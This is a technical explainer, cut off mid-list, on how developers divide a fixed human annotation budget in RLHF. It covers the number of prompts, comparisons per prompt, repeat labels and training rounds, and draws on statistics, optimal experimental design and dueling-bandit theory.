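# Dividing a fixed human feedback budget among prompts, comparisons and training rounds

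## What a feedback budget buys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a scoring rule written in advance by an engineer. Developers of language models use it for qualities that are hard to define with a formula, such as helpfulness or good sense about a risky request. Most of the judgments are comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. This takes time and money, so every developer must decide how to divide a feedback budget, which is the total annotator time or money available for judging model outputs. Developers can spend it on many different requests, several pairs of responses to each request, or second opinions on the same pair. They can also save some of it until the model has improved, and then have people judge its new responses.

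Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. They note that judging is much easier than demonstrating, and that the judge need not be good at the task. For example, someone who can't write a good sonnet can still say which of two is better.

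### The training cycle

The best-known version comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then came the cycle that consumes a feedback budget:

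1. The developers choose prompts. A prompt is the request or conversation to which the model responds.
2. The policy, which is the language model in training, generates two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Annotators compare the responses. A comparison puts two responses to the same prompt before an annotator, and a label is one annotator's verdict on one comparison.
4. The developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that predicts how highly people would rate a response.
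5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher predicted rewards. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text that people judged, and a policy that strays too far can find responses that score well and read badly.

The developers can then start again with the improved policy. One pass through collecting feedback, updating the model and sampling new responses is a round. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the models they had trained on example answers, and some from later policies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used much shorter rounds. They updated the reward model and the policy roughly every week and gave each new policy to the crowdworkers.

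People are involved only in the third step. Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of responses without taking annotators' time, and Ouyang and colleagues ran the last step on prompts that had no human labels. The value of a label therefore depends on how much it improves the reward model's scoring of responses that nobody will read.

### From verdicts to rewards

The reward model needs a rule that connects a number per response to a verdict on a pair. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

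$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should choose A. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another but not whether either is good.

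Training adjusts the rewards to make the labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict. In the example, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B gives a loss of 1.31, so the loss is about four times as large for the surprising label. That is a problem when the surprising label is a mistake. The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had been equally hard and the annotators had judged independently, that rate would mean that the better response won about 84% of individual verdicts, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.6. About one label in six would then favour the worse response. Real comparisons vary widely in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to the noise, but it explains why a developer might pay to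 have the same comparison labelled twice.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the objective in the fifth step above, reward minus a penalty for drift, and solves it analytically. In the solution, the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the probability that the trained policy gives the response divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting loss trains the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and giving most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO uses no reinforcement learning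 and, in its basic version, samples no new responses during training. It still needs prompts, comparisons and labels, so it does not remove the budget problem. If anything, the choice of prompts matters more, because the basic method has no reward model to apply what was learned to unlabelled prompts.

### Whose responses the annotators read

On-policy data consists of comparisons between responses sampled from the current policy, while off-policy data uses responses from an older or different model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, to cover responses from the same family of models. The case for on-policy data is that it directs annotators' attention to the model's current mistakes. Developers can reuse off-policy data, and it may contain better responses than the model can yet write.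 The developers of two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used entirely off-policy comparisons, pairing preferred responses from a large Qwen model with rejected responses from a very small one.

Whether on-policy data, meaning the model's own responses, works better than off-policy data depends on the model and the stage of training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several small models with DPO on both kinds, using the reward model PairRM as a simulated annotator. They measured length-corrected win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. One round of on-policy data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for off-policy data. Zephyr, which started much lower, gained 5.6 points from on-policy data and 12.7 from off-policy data. After that off-policy round,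 Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from on-policy data, compared with 3.0 from more off-policy data. The researchers conclude that a model needs varied responses early on and high-quality ones later. Because they used one simulated annotator and a handful of small models, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Preference labels go out of date during training because every update moves the policy away from the responses that people have already judged. Commercial vendors commonly deliver preference data in weekly batches over a typical contract of six weeks, and Lambert warns that batches often go stale if a team cannot train on them immediately.

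### The budget as an equation

A plan has to fix four quantities: the number of rounds *T* and, within each round *t*, the number of prompts *n*, the comparisons per prompt *m* and the labels per comparison *k*. The total cost is then a sum over rounds:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( n_t\, c_{\text{prompt}} + n_t m_t\, c_{\text{pair}} + n_t m_t k_t\, c_{\text{label}} \right)$$

The first cost covers writing a prompt, or taking one from user traffic and checking it for duplicates and personal data. The second covers generating the responses and discarding unusable pairs. The third covers an annotator's reading and deciding. It rises with annotation depth, or how much the developer buys per comparison. Repeat labels add to *k*, while strength ratings, written reasons, edits or expert time make each label more expensive. A planner can also add a fixed charge per round for retraining and testing,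 which makes many short rounds more expensive.

A budget of 1,000 annotator hours provides 60,000 minutes of labeling. We assume for now that prompts and responses cost nothing. *PERSONAJUDGE (2026)* reports that its 21 evaluators took about 57 seconds on average to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, so a minute per label is reasonable for everyday material. For detailed work, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans (2025)* reports 455 seconds per comparison, in which annotators chose between two long responses to a difficult query and marked the passages they liked and disliked.

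| Plan | Prompts | Comparisons per prompt | Labels per comparison | Minutes per label | Different comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 60,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Repeated | 4,000 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 12,000 |
| Detailed | 7,900 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 | 7,900 |

The wide plan covers fifteen times as many prompts as the repeated one, but nobody checks its verdicts. The detailed plan collects few comparisons but would yield some 82,000 training pairs. A language model rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the original, so each comparison yielded about 10.4 training pairs. The shortfall in comparisons comes mostly from the length and difficulty of the texts, and very little from the marking. Even a plain verdict on the same responses took 419 seconds, so 1,000 hours would yield only about 8,600 comparisons.

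If each prompt also takes a minute of someone's time, the wide plan shrinks by half, to 30,000 prompts, because it needs a new prompt for every label. The repeated plan needs one only for every fifteen labels, so it drops from 4,000 prompts to 3,750. The time needed to cover more prompts therefore depends heavily on where the prompts come from. The same number of labels can also be collected in different numbers of rounds. A developer could collect the original wide plan's 60,000 labels all at once or in six rounds of 10,000. With six rounds, five-sixths of the labels would be for responses from updated policies.

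### Pairs, responses and minutes

Annotators can also rank several responses at once. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

Those 36 pairs provide much less information than 36 separate comparisons. They involve only nine responses, each of which appears in eight pairs, so an annotator who overlooks a factual error in one response can misjudge eight pairs. Many of the verdicts also follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, placing A above C adds no information. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 independent yes-or-no verdicts could carry 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in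 a single pass, in effect memorising responses that appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses, so that each prompt counted once.

The word "budget" is ambiguous because it can count pairs compared or responses read. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons but requires reading only nine responses. Making 36 separate comparisons, each between two new responses, would require reading 72. Two plans with the same budget in pairs can therefore differ eightfold in how much people have to read.

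Annotation time seems to depend more on the amount of reading than on the number of pairs. In *Beyond Labels (2026)*, crowdworkers ranked sets of words by sentiment, and linear growth in the number of words fitted their answering times better than quadratic growth. Single words can be read at a glance, however, while ranking nine essays requires a good deal of memory and rereading. Annotators also don't read everything they are shown. *Tracing How Annotators Think (2025)*, a mouse-tracking study of people comparing responses, points out that deciding after reading a small share of the words can be quite reasonable, for instance when one response is far too long. Minutes come closest to what a developer pays for, but an experiment can measure them only with real people.

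### Why researchers simulate annotators

Many experiments use simulated annotators, which are reward models or language models that supply labels in place of people. To find the best way to divide a budget, a researcher has to train a model under each plan, and buying new human labels every time would be too expensive. Lambert estimates that a label costs less than a cent from a simulated annotator and a dollar or more from a person.

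*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simulated annotators could replace human ones. The simulated annotators cost $12 per 1,000 labels, against $300 for crowdworkers, and matched the majority verdict of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The researchers then used the same methods to train models on simulated labels and on human labels, and ranked the methods in each case. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, so the simulated labels worked for choosing between training methods.

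The simulation worked because Dubois and colleagues deliberately made its labels less consistent. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people just as well, but its verdicts differed from its own majority only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Policies trained on its labels seemed to improve throughout training, while policies trained on human labels improved and then declined. They reproduced the decline by drawing labels from a pool of 13 different simulated annotators and flipping a quarter of the labels at random. The random flips alone seemed enough to cause the decline, though it was strongest when combined with the varied annotators.

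If an annotator always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a second label adds no information, so an experiment with such an annotator is guaranteed to favor plans that collect new comparisons over plans that repeat old ones. Repeats also don't correct a consistent error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Averaging five labels reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce a model's bias toward long answers.

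Real disagreement is also more than random flipping. People are sometimes inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response only 68% of the time. People also disagree because they want different things, and a simulation can erase differences that the developer needed to know about. *Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)* warns of this for contested subjects such as hate speech, because language-model judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. *AltRA-Test (2026)* tested whether a model could replace one person on a panel without lowering the panel's agreement. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Even a pass is weak evidence when the people themselves hardly agree, as was the case for most of the datasets of preferences about generated outputs.

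Human annotators may also tire, unlike simulated ones. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora (2026)* followed three people through seven batches of sentiment labelling. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three people, the long runs were concentrated in the later batches, where agreement also fell most steeply. The evidence for side-by-side preferences is thinner. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation (2025)* reports that quality declined by the hour, but its groups had only five annotators each. If the pattern holds, the last label of a shift costs as much as the first but is worth less. Hurrying people is not a remedy, because time pressure encourages them to judge by superficial features, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* cautions.

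Some annotators read faster than others. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? (2026)*, seven annotators judged the same 60 pairs of stories, each story about 450 words long, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. The researchers examined one very rapid annotator, a professional reader, and found no sign that this person's verdicts skewed the results. But the fastest reader produces nearly four times as many labels an hour as the slowest. If a developer pays both for the same hours and trains on everything they produce, the fastest reader's taste will count almost four times as much as the slowest's.

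## Statistical theory when the plan is fixed in advance

A developer who fixes the plan in advance chooses every prompt, comparison and repeat label before seeing any verdicts. Survey designers face a similar problem when they decide how many schools to visit and how many pupils to test in each, and their solution is a good place to start.

### Prompts or comparisons per prompt

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer a new model to an old one. Annotators judge *m* comparisons on each of *n* prompts. The results vary for two reasons. The new model does better on some prompts than on others, and the variance of its true win rate from prompt to prompt is *a*. Verdicts on a single prompt also vary, because the models write different responses each time and annotators disagree. That variance is *b*. The variance of the overall average is then

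$$\frac{a}{n} + \frac{b}{nm}$$

Extra comparisons per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. If a prompt costs *c*ₚ and a comparison costs *c*_c, a budget *B* pays for *n* = *B*/(*c*ₚ + *m c*_c) prompts. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(a c_p + b c_c + a c_c\, m + \frac{b c_p}{m}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One rises with *m* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

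$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{b\, c_p}{a\, c_c}}$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives the same square-root rule for responses that a reward model scores, with computing costs in place of annotators' time.

Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and each comparison takes four minutes. If a prompt takes one minute to prepare, the best number of comparisons per prompt is √(4 × 1 / 4), or 1. If an expert needs sixteen minutes to write the prompt, it is √(4 × 16 / 4), or 4. The values of *a* and *b* affect the result only through the ratio of *b* to *a*. For an average win rate of 50%, a ratio of 4 means that win rates on individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The table applies this to a budget of 1,000 hours.

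| Comparisons per prompt | One-minute prompts | Standard error of win rate | Sixteen-minute prompts | Standard error of win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.46 points | 3,000 | 0.91 points |
| 2 | 6,667 | 0.47 points | 2,500 | 0.77 points |
| 4 | 3,529 | 0.53 points | 1,875 | 0.73 points |
| 8 | 1,818 | 0.64 points | 1,250 | 0.77 points |

Small departures from the best number of comparisons per prompt don't matter much. When prompts are expensive, two or eight comparisons are nearly as good as four, so a small pilot study can estimate *a* and *b* well enough. Large departures matter more. When prompts are cheap, using eight comparisons per prompt instead of one raises the standard error by 41%.

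This rule is for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training a reward model. Differences between prompts just add noise to an average, but a reward model has to learn them, because a good answer to a medical question has little in common with a good limerick. The rule also treats the comparisons on a prompt as independent, although pairs from the same ranking share responses. Both problems probably favour more prompts than the rule gives, but it can't be used to calculate how many more.

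### A second label or a new comparison

Suppose annotators pick the better response with probability *p*, and a reward model has to learn whether some feature, such as citing a source, tends to make responses better. Each label is a vote for or against the feature. If annotators never erred, the votes would lean slightly in the right direction. Errors multiply that lean by 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for perfect annotators and 0 for those who guess. Over *N* comparisons, the total lean grows in proportion to *N*(2*p* − 1), while the random variation grows only as √*N*. The strength of the evidence is the square of their ratio, which is proportional to *N*(2*p* − 1)², so each label's value for learning which response is better scales with (2*p* − 1)².

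A label that is right with probability *p* = 0.75 is worth 0.25, on a scale where a perfect label is worth 1. Three labels on three new comparisons are therefore worth 0.75. If the developer instead puts all three on the same comparison and takes the majority verdict, the dataset is cleaner but contains less information. The verdict is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84.4%, so it is worth (2 × 0.844 − 1)², or 0.47.

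Repeat labels can still be the better choice if comparisons are expensive to prepare. If preparing a comparison costs *x* times as much as a label, each comparison costs as much as *x* + 3 labels under the majority plan and *x* + 1 under the single-label plan. At *p* = 0.75, the two plans give equal value for money when *x* is about 1.25.

| Annotator accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of three | Value of three fresh labels | Value of the majority | Preparation cost at which repeats break even |
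|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 75% | 84.4% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.25 labels |
| 84% | 93.1% | 1.39 | 0.74 | 2.3 labels |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |

The 84% row matches the rough estimate for InstructGPT's annotators in the previous section. At that accuracy, if a comparison takes a minute to judge, collecting three labels for it makes sense only if it takes more than two minutes to prepare. Sampling two responses to a prompt from user traffic takes far less time than that. A prompt that takes an expert sixteen minutes to prepare is well above the threshold, but the developer could use it for several different comparisons instead of repeating one.

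A majority vote also discards information, because a vote of 3–0 is stronger evidence than a vote of 2–1. At *p* = 0.75, weighting each comparison by its split raises the value of three labels from 0.47 to 0.52 and lowers the break-even point to about 0.9 labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows in a simplified theoretical model that keeping every label speeds up learning if the method models the labelling process faithfully or can learn it, but that using aggregated labels is more robust.

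The same factor appears when developers correct DPO for wrong labels. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the corrected loss subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of labels that are flipped. This divisor equals 2*p* − 1. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, dividing by this factor doubles the random error, so the developer needs four times as many labels to compensate. The correction also requires an estimate of ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes in its theory that the learner knows the flip rate, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

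Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved an upper bound on the error of an image classifier trained with a fixed number of annotations. When extra images cost nothing, one label per image gives the lowest bound if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. At 75%, the bound is about 16% lower with three labels per image than with one. This seems to set a minimum accuracy for labelling everything once, even though the calculation above favours labelling new comparisons whenever they are free.

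The conflict comes from how the bound depends on noise. With one label per image, the bound grows in proportion to 1/(2*p* − 1)², whereas the voting argument implies an error proportional to 1/(2*p* − 1). This upper bound is probably too pessimistic, since single labels came out best at much lower accuracies in the researchers' own experiments. The 82.5% figure is best read as a condition under which their proof works. They also credit Sheng and colleagues (2008) with showing that the value of repeated labels depends on the cost of a new example relative to the cost of a label, as in the break-even calculation.

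Developers may also want repeated labels to find careless annotators. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm does this with one label per example. It trains a model on everyone's labels, checks how often each worker disagrees with the model's predictions, gives unreliable workers less weight and trains again. Someone who answers at random disagrees far more often than someone careful. The method requires many labels from each worker and a model that is already fairly accurate. If a new model is wrong about some subject, the algorithm could give less weight to the only annotators who understand it.

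### Close calls

The (2*p* − 1)² rule implies that near-ties, where *p* is close to 0.5, are almost worthless, while textbooks on the Bradley-Terry model say they are the most informative comparisons. Both claims are right because they apply to different questions.

The textbook claim is that a label is most informative about the size of a reward difference when the two responses are equally good. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number, and here one label provides *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. This peaks at 0.25 when the rewards are equal and is only 0.045 when they differ by 3. At a difference of 3, annotators choose the better response about 95% of the time. They would do so about as often if the difference were 2.5 or 4, so their labels do little to distinguish between these values.

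The sign of the difference is another matter. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the number of labels needed to establish which response is better grows at least as fast as the inverse square of a small difference. Halving the difference makes the job four times as long. The following figures come from the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Reward difference | Annotators who choose the better response | Labels to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5 | Labels for a majority to be right 95% of the time |
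|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 16 | about 1,080 |
| 1 | 73% | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 95% | 89 | 1 |

The best comparisons to collect depend on how the reward model will be used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives an error bound for estimated reward differences that is tighter for pairs close in reward. When one response is much better than the other, a small error in the predicted probability becomes a large error in the estimated difference: mistaking 95% for 97% changes it by 0.53, while mistaking 50% for 52% changes it by only 0.08. In the same paper, Sun, Shen and Ton point out that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses just has to rank them correctly. In that case a developer can ignore most near-ties, since choosing the slightly worse of two almost equal responses does little harm. Reinforcement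 learning with a drift penalty also requires accurate reward differences, because it weighs the size of each gain in reward against the penalty.

Developers can get fewer near-ties by generating more varied responses. Sun, Shen and Ton calculate the share of correct labels when response quality follows a bell curve. The share depends on the variance of quality multiplied by the square of a number representing annotators' skill, so widening the spread of quality has the same effect as a proportional increase in skill. When this product rises from 1 to 10, the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 84.3%. If every comparison were equally hard, this increase would make each label worth almost four times as much.

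They also prove that annotators would label more accurately, on average, if they compared responses to different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality. It is less clear that this extra accuracy is useful, because part of the larger difference in quality comes from some prompts being easier to answer well, and a policy can't choose which prompt it receives.

Annotators can also split 50–50 when one response is much better than the other. Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In his model, an annotator's limited attention multiplies the reward difference before it enters the Bradley-Terry formula. When that difference is small, the information in a label is proportional to the square of attention. A developer who could double attention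 by paying for twice the time would therefore get four times the information for twice the price. Whether attention increases in proportion to time is an empirical question.

More labels can't fix this problem, and the choice of pairs can make it worse. Suppose A is the best response, B is second and C is worst. About 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but 88% prefer B to C because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The majority is right on every pair, but if each pair receives the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest reward because B's large margin over C outweighs its small deficit against A. Comparing A with B much more often than the other pairs would restore the right order.

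Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models, he found a small pattern that no single set of scores could reproduce. It made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected by chance. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the finding doesn't show that inattention caused it, because the data combine many voters and many kinds of prompt.

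### Choosing pairs by optimal design

So far every comparison has been interchangeable with every other one of the same difficulty. Optimal experimental design drops that assumption and asks which pairs, out of a large pool of unlabelled ones, would tell the developer most. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply it to a single batch of labels:

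1. Turn each response, together with its prompt, into a list of *d* numbers called an embedding. Developers can usually get one by removing the last layer of the language model. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights.
2. For every candidate pair, subtract one embedding from the other. Call the result *z*. The verdict depends only on the weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, so two responses with nearly identical embeddings teach almost nothing, however good they are.
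3. Give each pair a share π(*z*) of the labels, and add up the information these shares would provide in a matrix *V*.
4. Find the shares that minimise the uncertainty about the worst-known pair in the pool. The formulas are

$$V(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, z z^\top \qquad\qquad g(\pi) = \max_z\; z^\top V(\pi)^{-1} z$$

5. Compute the shares with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It starts from an even spread, finds the pair with the greatest uncertainty, moves some of the budget to it and repeats until the uncertainty is close to its minimum.
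6. Send the chosen pairs to annotators, with as many labels for each as its share requires, and fit the weights once.

Suppose responses differ in only two ways, length and accuracy. In a pool of 100 pairs, 99 differ by the same amount in length and one differs by that amount in accuracy. If a developer spreads the labels evenly across the pairs, 99% of them go to the length pairs and *g* is 100. The optimal design gives half the labels to the accuracy pair and half to the length pairs, which lowers *g* to 2 and makes the highest variance among the pairs fifty times smaller.

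This is another reason to repeat labels. The developer in the example buys many labels on the accuracy pair because no other pair in the pool contains the same information. Labels on a second accuracy pair would work just as well, and would be safer if the reward isn't really a weighted sum.

The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem shows that the smallest possible *g* is *d*, and that some optimal design uses at most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different pairs. For an embedding of 100 numbers, the limit is 5,050 pairs, however large the pool. For 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, it is about 8.4 million, which is too high to be useful in practice.

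Scheid and colleagues measure success by simple regret, the reward lost on the worst prompt when the developer picks the response the fitted model ranks highest instead of the best one. With *T* labels, it shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/√*T*. They prove that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The rate is more useful than the guarantee, because their rewards run from −1 to 1, so regret can never exceed 2, and with *d* = 100 their upper bound drops below 2 only after more than 30 million labels. They report no experiments.

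The method needs the whole pool of prompts and responses at the start. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time, and the developer must choose a pair from each before seeing the next, no algorithm can guarantee that regret will shrink. In their counterexample, every prompt but the last offers pairs that differ in one respect, and the last offers a pair that differs in another, so labels on the earlier prompts give no information about the last one. It is therefore worth building a cheap pool of varied prompts before paying for labels.

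The full Fisher information of a comparison multiplies the *z* term by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for near-ties. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes the result as a balance between exploring widely different embeddings and avoiding comparisons with an obvious winner. But *p* depends on the rewards the developer is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains that such designs are therefore only "locally" optimal, meaning optimal for one particular guess at the rewards. Scheid and colleagues avoid the guess by assuming that rewards are bounded, so that no comparison is too lopsided, and leaving *p* out of the design. The alternative is to label some pairs, estimate the rewards and use the estimates to choose the next pairs, but then the plan is no longer fixed in advance.

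### Prompts and machine-generated samples

Optimal design puts no price on a prompt. The bound that Tang and colleagues published in 2026 does, although most of what it prices is computing. They consider a policy that generates *K* responses to each of *n* prompts, with a learned reward model scoring them. The bound limits the gap between the average score the developer sees and the policy's true performance. Part of that gap is sampling error, which is proportional to

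$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

If every response costs the same and prompts are free, the total *nK* is fixed. The second term is then constant, and the first is smallest at *K* = 1. With 60,000 responses, this part of the bound is 50% larger with four responses per prompt than with one.

Prompts aren't quite free for a computer, because the model must process the prompt before it writes anything and can reuse that work for further responses. When Tang and colleagues include this cost, the best number of responses per prompt becomes

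$$K^* = \left(\frac{\text{cost of processing a prompt}}{\text{cost of generating a response}}\right)^{2/3}$$

with a minimum of 1. A prompt that costs eight times as much as a response justifies four responses. When a short question gets a long answer, the prompt is usually the cheaper part, and the rule gives one.

The bound gives a two-thirds power instead of the two-stage rule's square root because it adds two worst-case errors, whereas the two-stage rule adds two variances. The bound uses only the range of possible scores, not how much scores actually vary between and within prompts. Tang and colleagues offer the square-root rule as a refinement for when those variances are available, and it is the better choice for a developer with a pilot study. With the earlier cost and variance ratios, both 4, the square-root rule gives four responses per prompt, while the two-thirds law gives about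 2.5.

Human labels affect the bound through another term, the reward model's typical error on its training data multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is 1 when the training data match the policy's current prompts and responses, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the current ones. The prompt part of the factor is then √(0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56²), or about 1.7, so under the bound the reward model's error can be up to 1.7 times as large on the current prompts as on its training data. Generating more responses doesn't reduce this term.

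The developer can shrink it by collecting more labels, which should make the reward model more accurate, or by collecting labels on prompts and responses closer to those the policy now handles. Tang and colleagues don't derive a formula for dividing labels between the two. The part of the factor that depends on responses also grows as labels go out of date during training. A developer who buys every label at the start can't know which way the policy will move.

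## Dueling-bandit theory on choosing comparisons and rounds

A developer who has seen some verdicts can use them to decide which comparisons to request next. The standard mathematical model of this is the dueling bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, a gambler has to find the best of several machines by playing them and watching what they pay. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options, sees only which one won, and picks again. This problem arises when a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods and counts clicks as votes.

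In the contextual version, the learner sees a context before it chooses, and the best option can depend on the context. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) gives a user's search query as an example. For a language model, the prompt is the context and the possible responses are the options.

### Low regret or a good final policy

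Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, the total loss from choosing options worse than the best one while learning. Suppose response A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 80% of the time. An equally good response would lose to A only half the time, so B falls short by 0.1 and C by 0.3. Under the usual definition, each comparison adds the average of the two shortfalls to the regret. Comparing B with C adds 0.2, comparing A with B adds 0.05, and comparing A with itself adds nothing. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) also defines weak regret, which counts only the better option's shortfall in each pair, so comparing A with C adds nothing.

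Comparing A with itself also gives no information, yet a learner that minimises regret ends up doing it. The algorithm in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) drops options as they lose and, when one is left, compares it with itself for all the remaining trials. This is sensible for a live service, where every poor response reaches a user. With paid annotators, it would waste the rest of the budget. Annotators lose nothing by reading a bad response, and the developer only cares how good the policy is once the budget is spent.

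Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, treat these as two separate problems. During training, the aim is a good final policy from few labels. During deployment, the model has to answer users well while it gathers their feedback. Like Scheid and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the *d* numbers in an embedding. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds after *T* comparisons are

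$$\text{shortfall of the final policy} \lesssim d\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}} \qquad\qquad \text{regret} \lesssim d\sqrt{\kappa T}$$

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the shortfall. The regret bound is the shortfall bound multiplied by *T*, so in the worst case the two problems are about equally hard. They still require different comparisons, as the example of A against itself shows.

The factor κ equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability under the Bradley-Terry model that the better response wins in the most one-sided comparison the assumptions allow. κ is about 22 if rewards can differ by at most 3 and about 405 if they can differ by up to 6, so the same guarantee takes 18 times as many labels in the second case.

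### Prompts that random sampling misses

Developers commonly draw prompts at random from a pool. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use a counterexample to prove that this can leave the policy with a large error.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 prompts with two responses each. For 9,999 ordinary prompts, the two responses are equally cautious and the better one is friendlier. The last prompt is a dangerous request, and its better response is less friendly but much more cautious. Annotators value both qualities and hardly ever make a mistake. A developer who labels 100 prompts at random has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous request. The developer can then learn from the labels only that friendliness is good, so the fitted policy gives the friendly answer to the dangerous request. In Das and colleagues' construction, this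 error reduces reward by about 9.2 units.

This case is extreme because there are far more prompts than labels and Das and colleagues score the policy on its single worst prompt. The loss averaged over the whole pool is 0.0009, which a developer could ignore if they were interested in average quality, but not if they were worried about rare dangerous requests.

Their remedy, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and both responses:

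1. Fit the reward weights to the labels collected so far.
2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses whose reward difference is the most uncertain.
3. Among those pairs, pick the one with the greatest uncertainty and buy one label for it.
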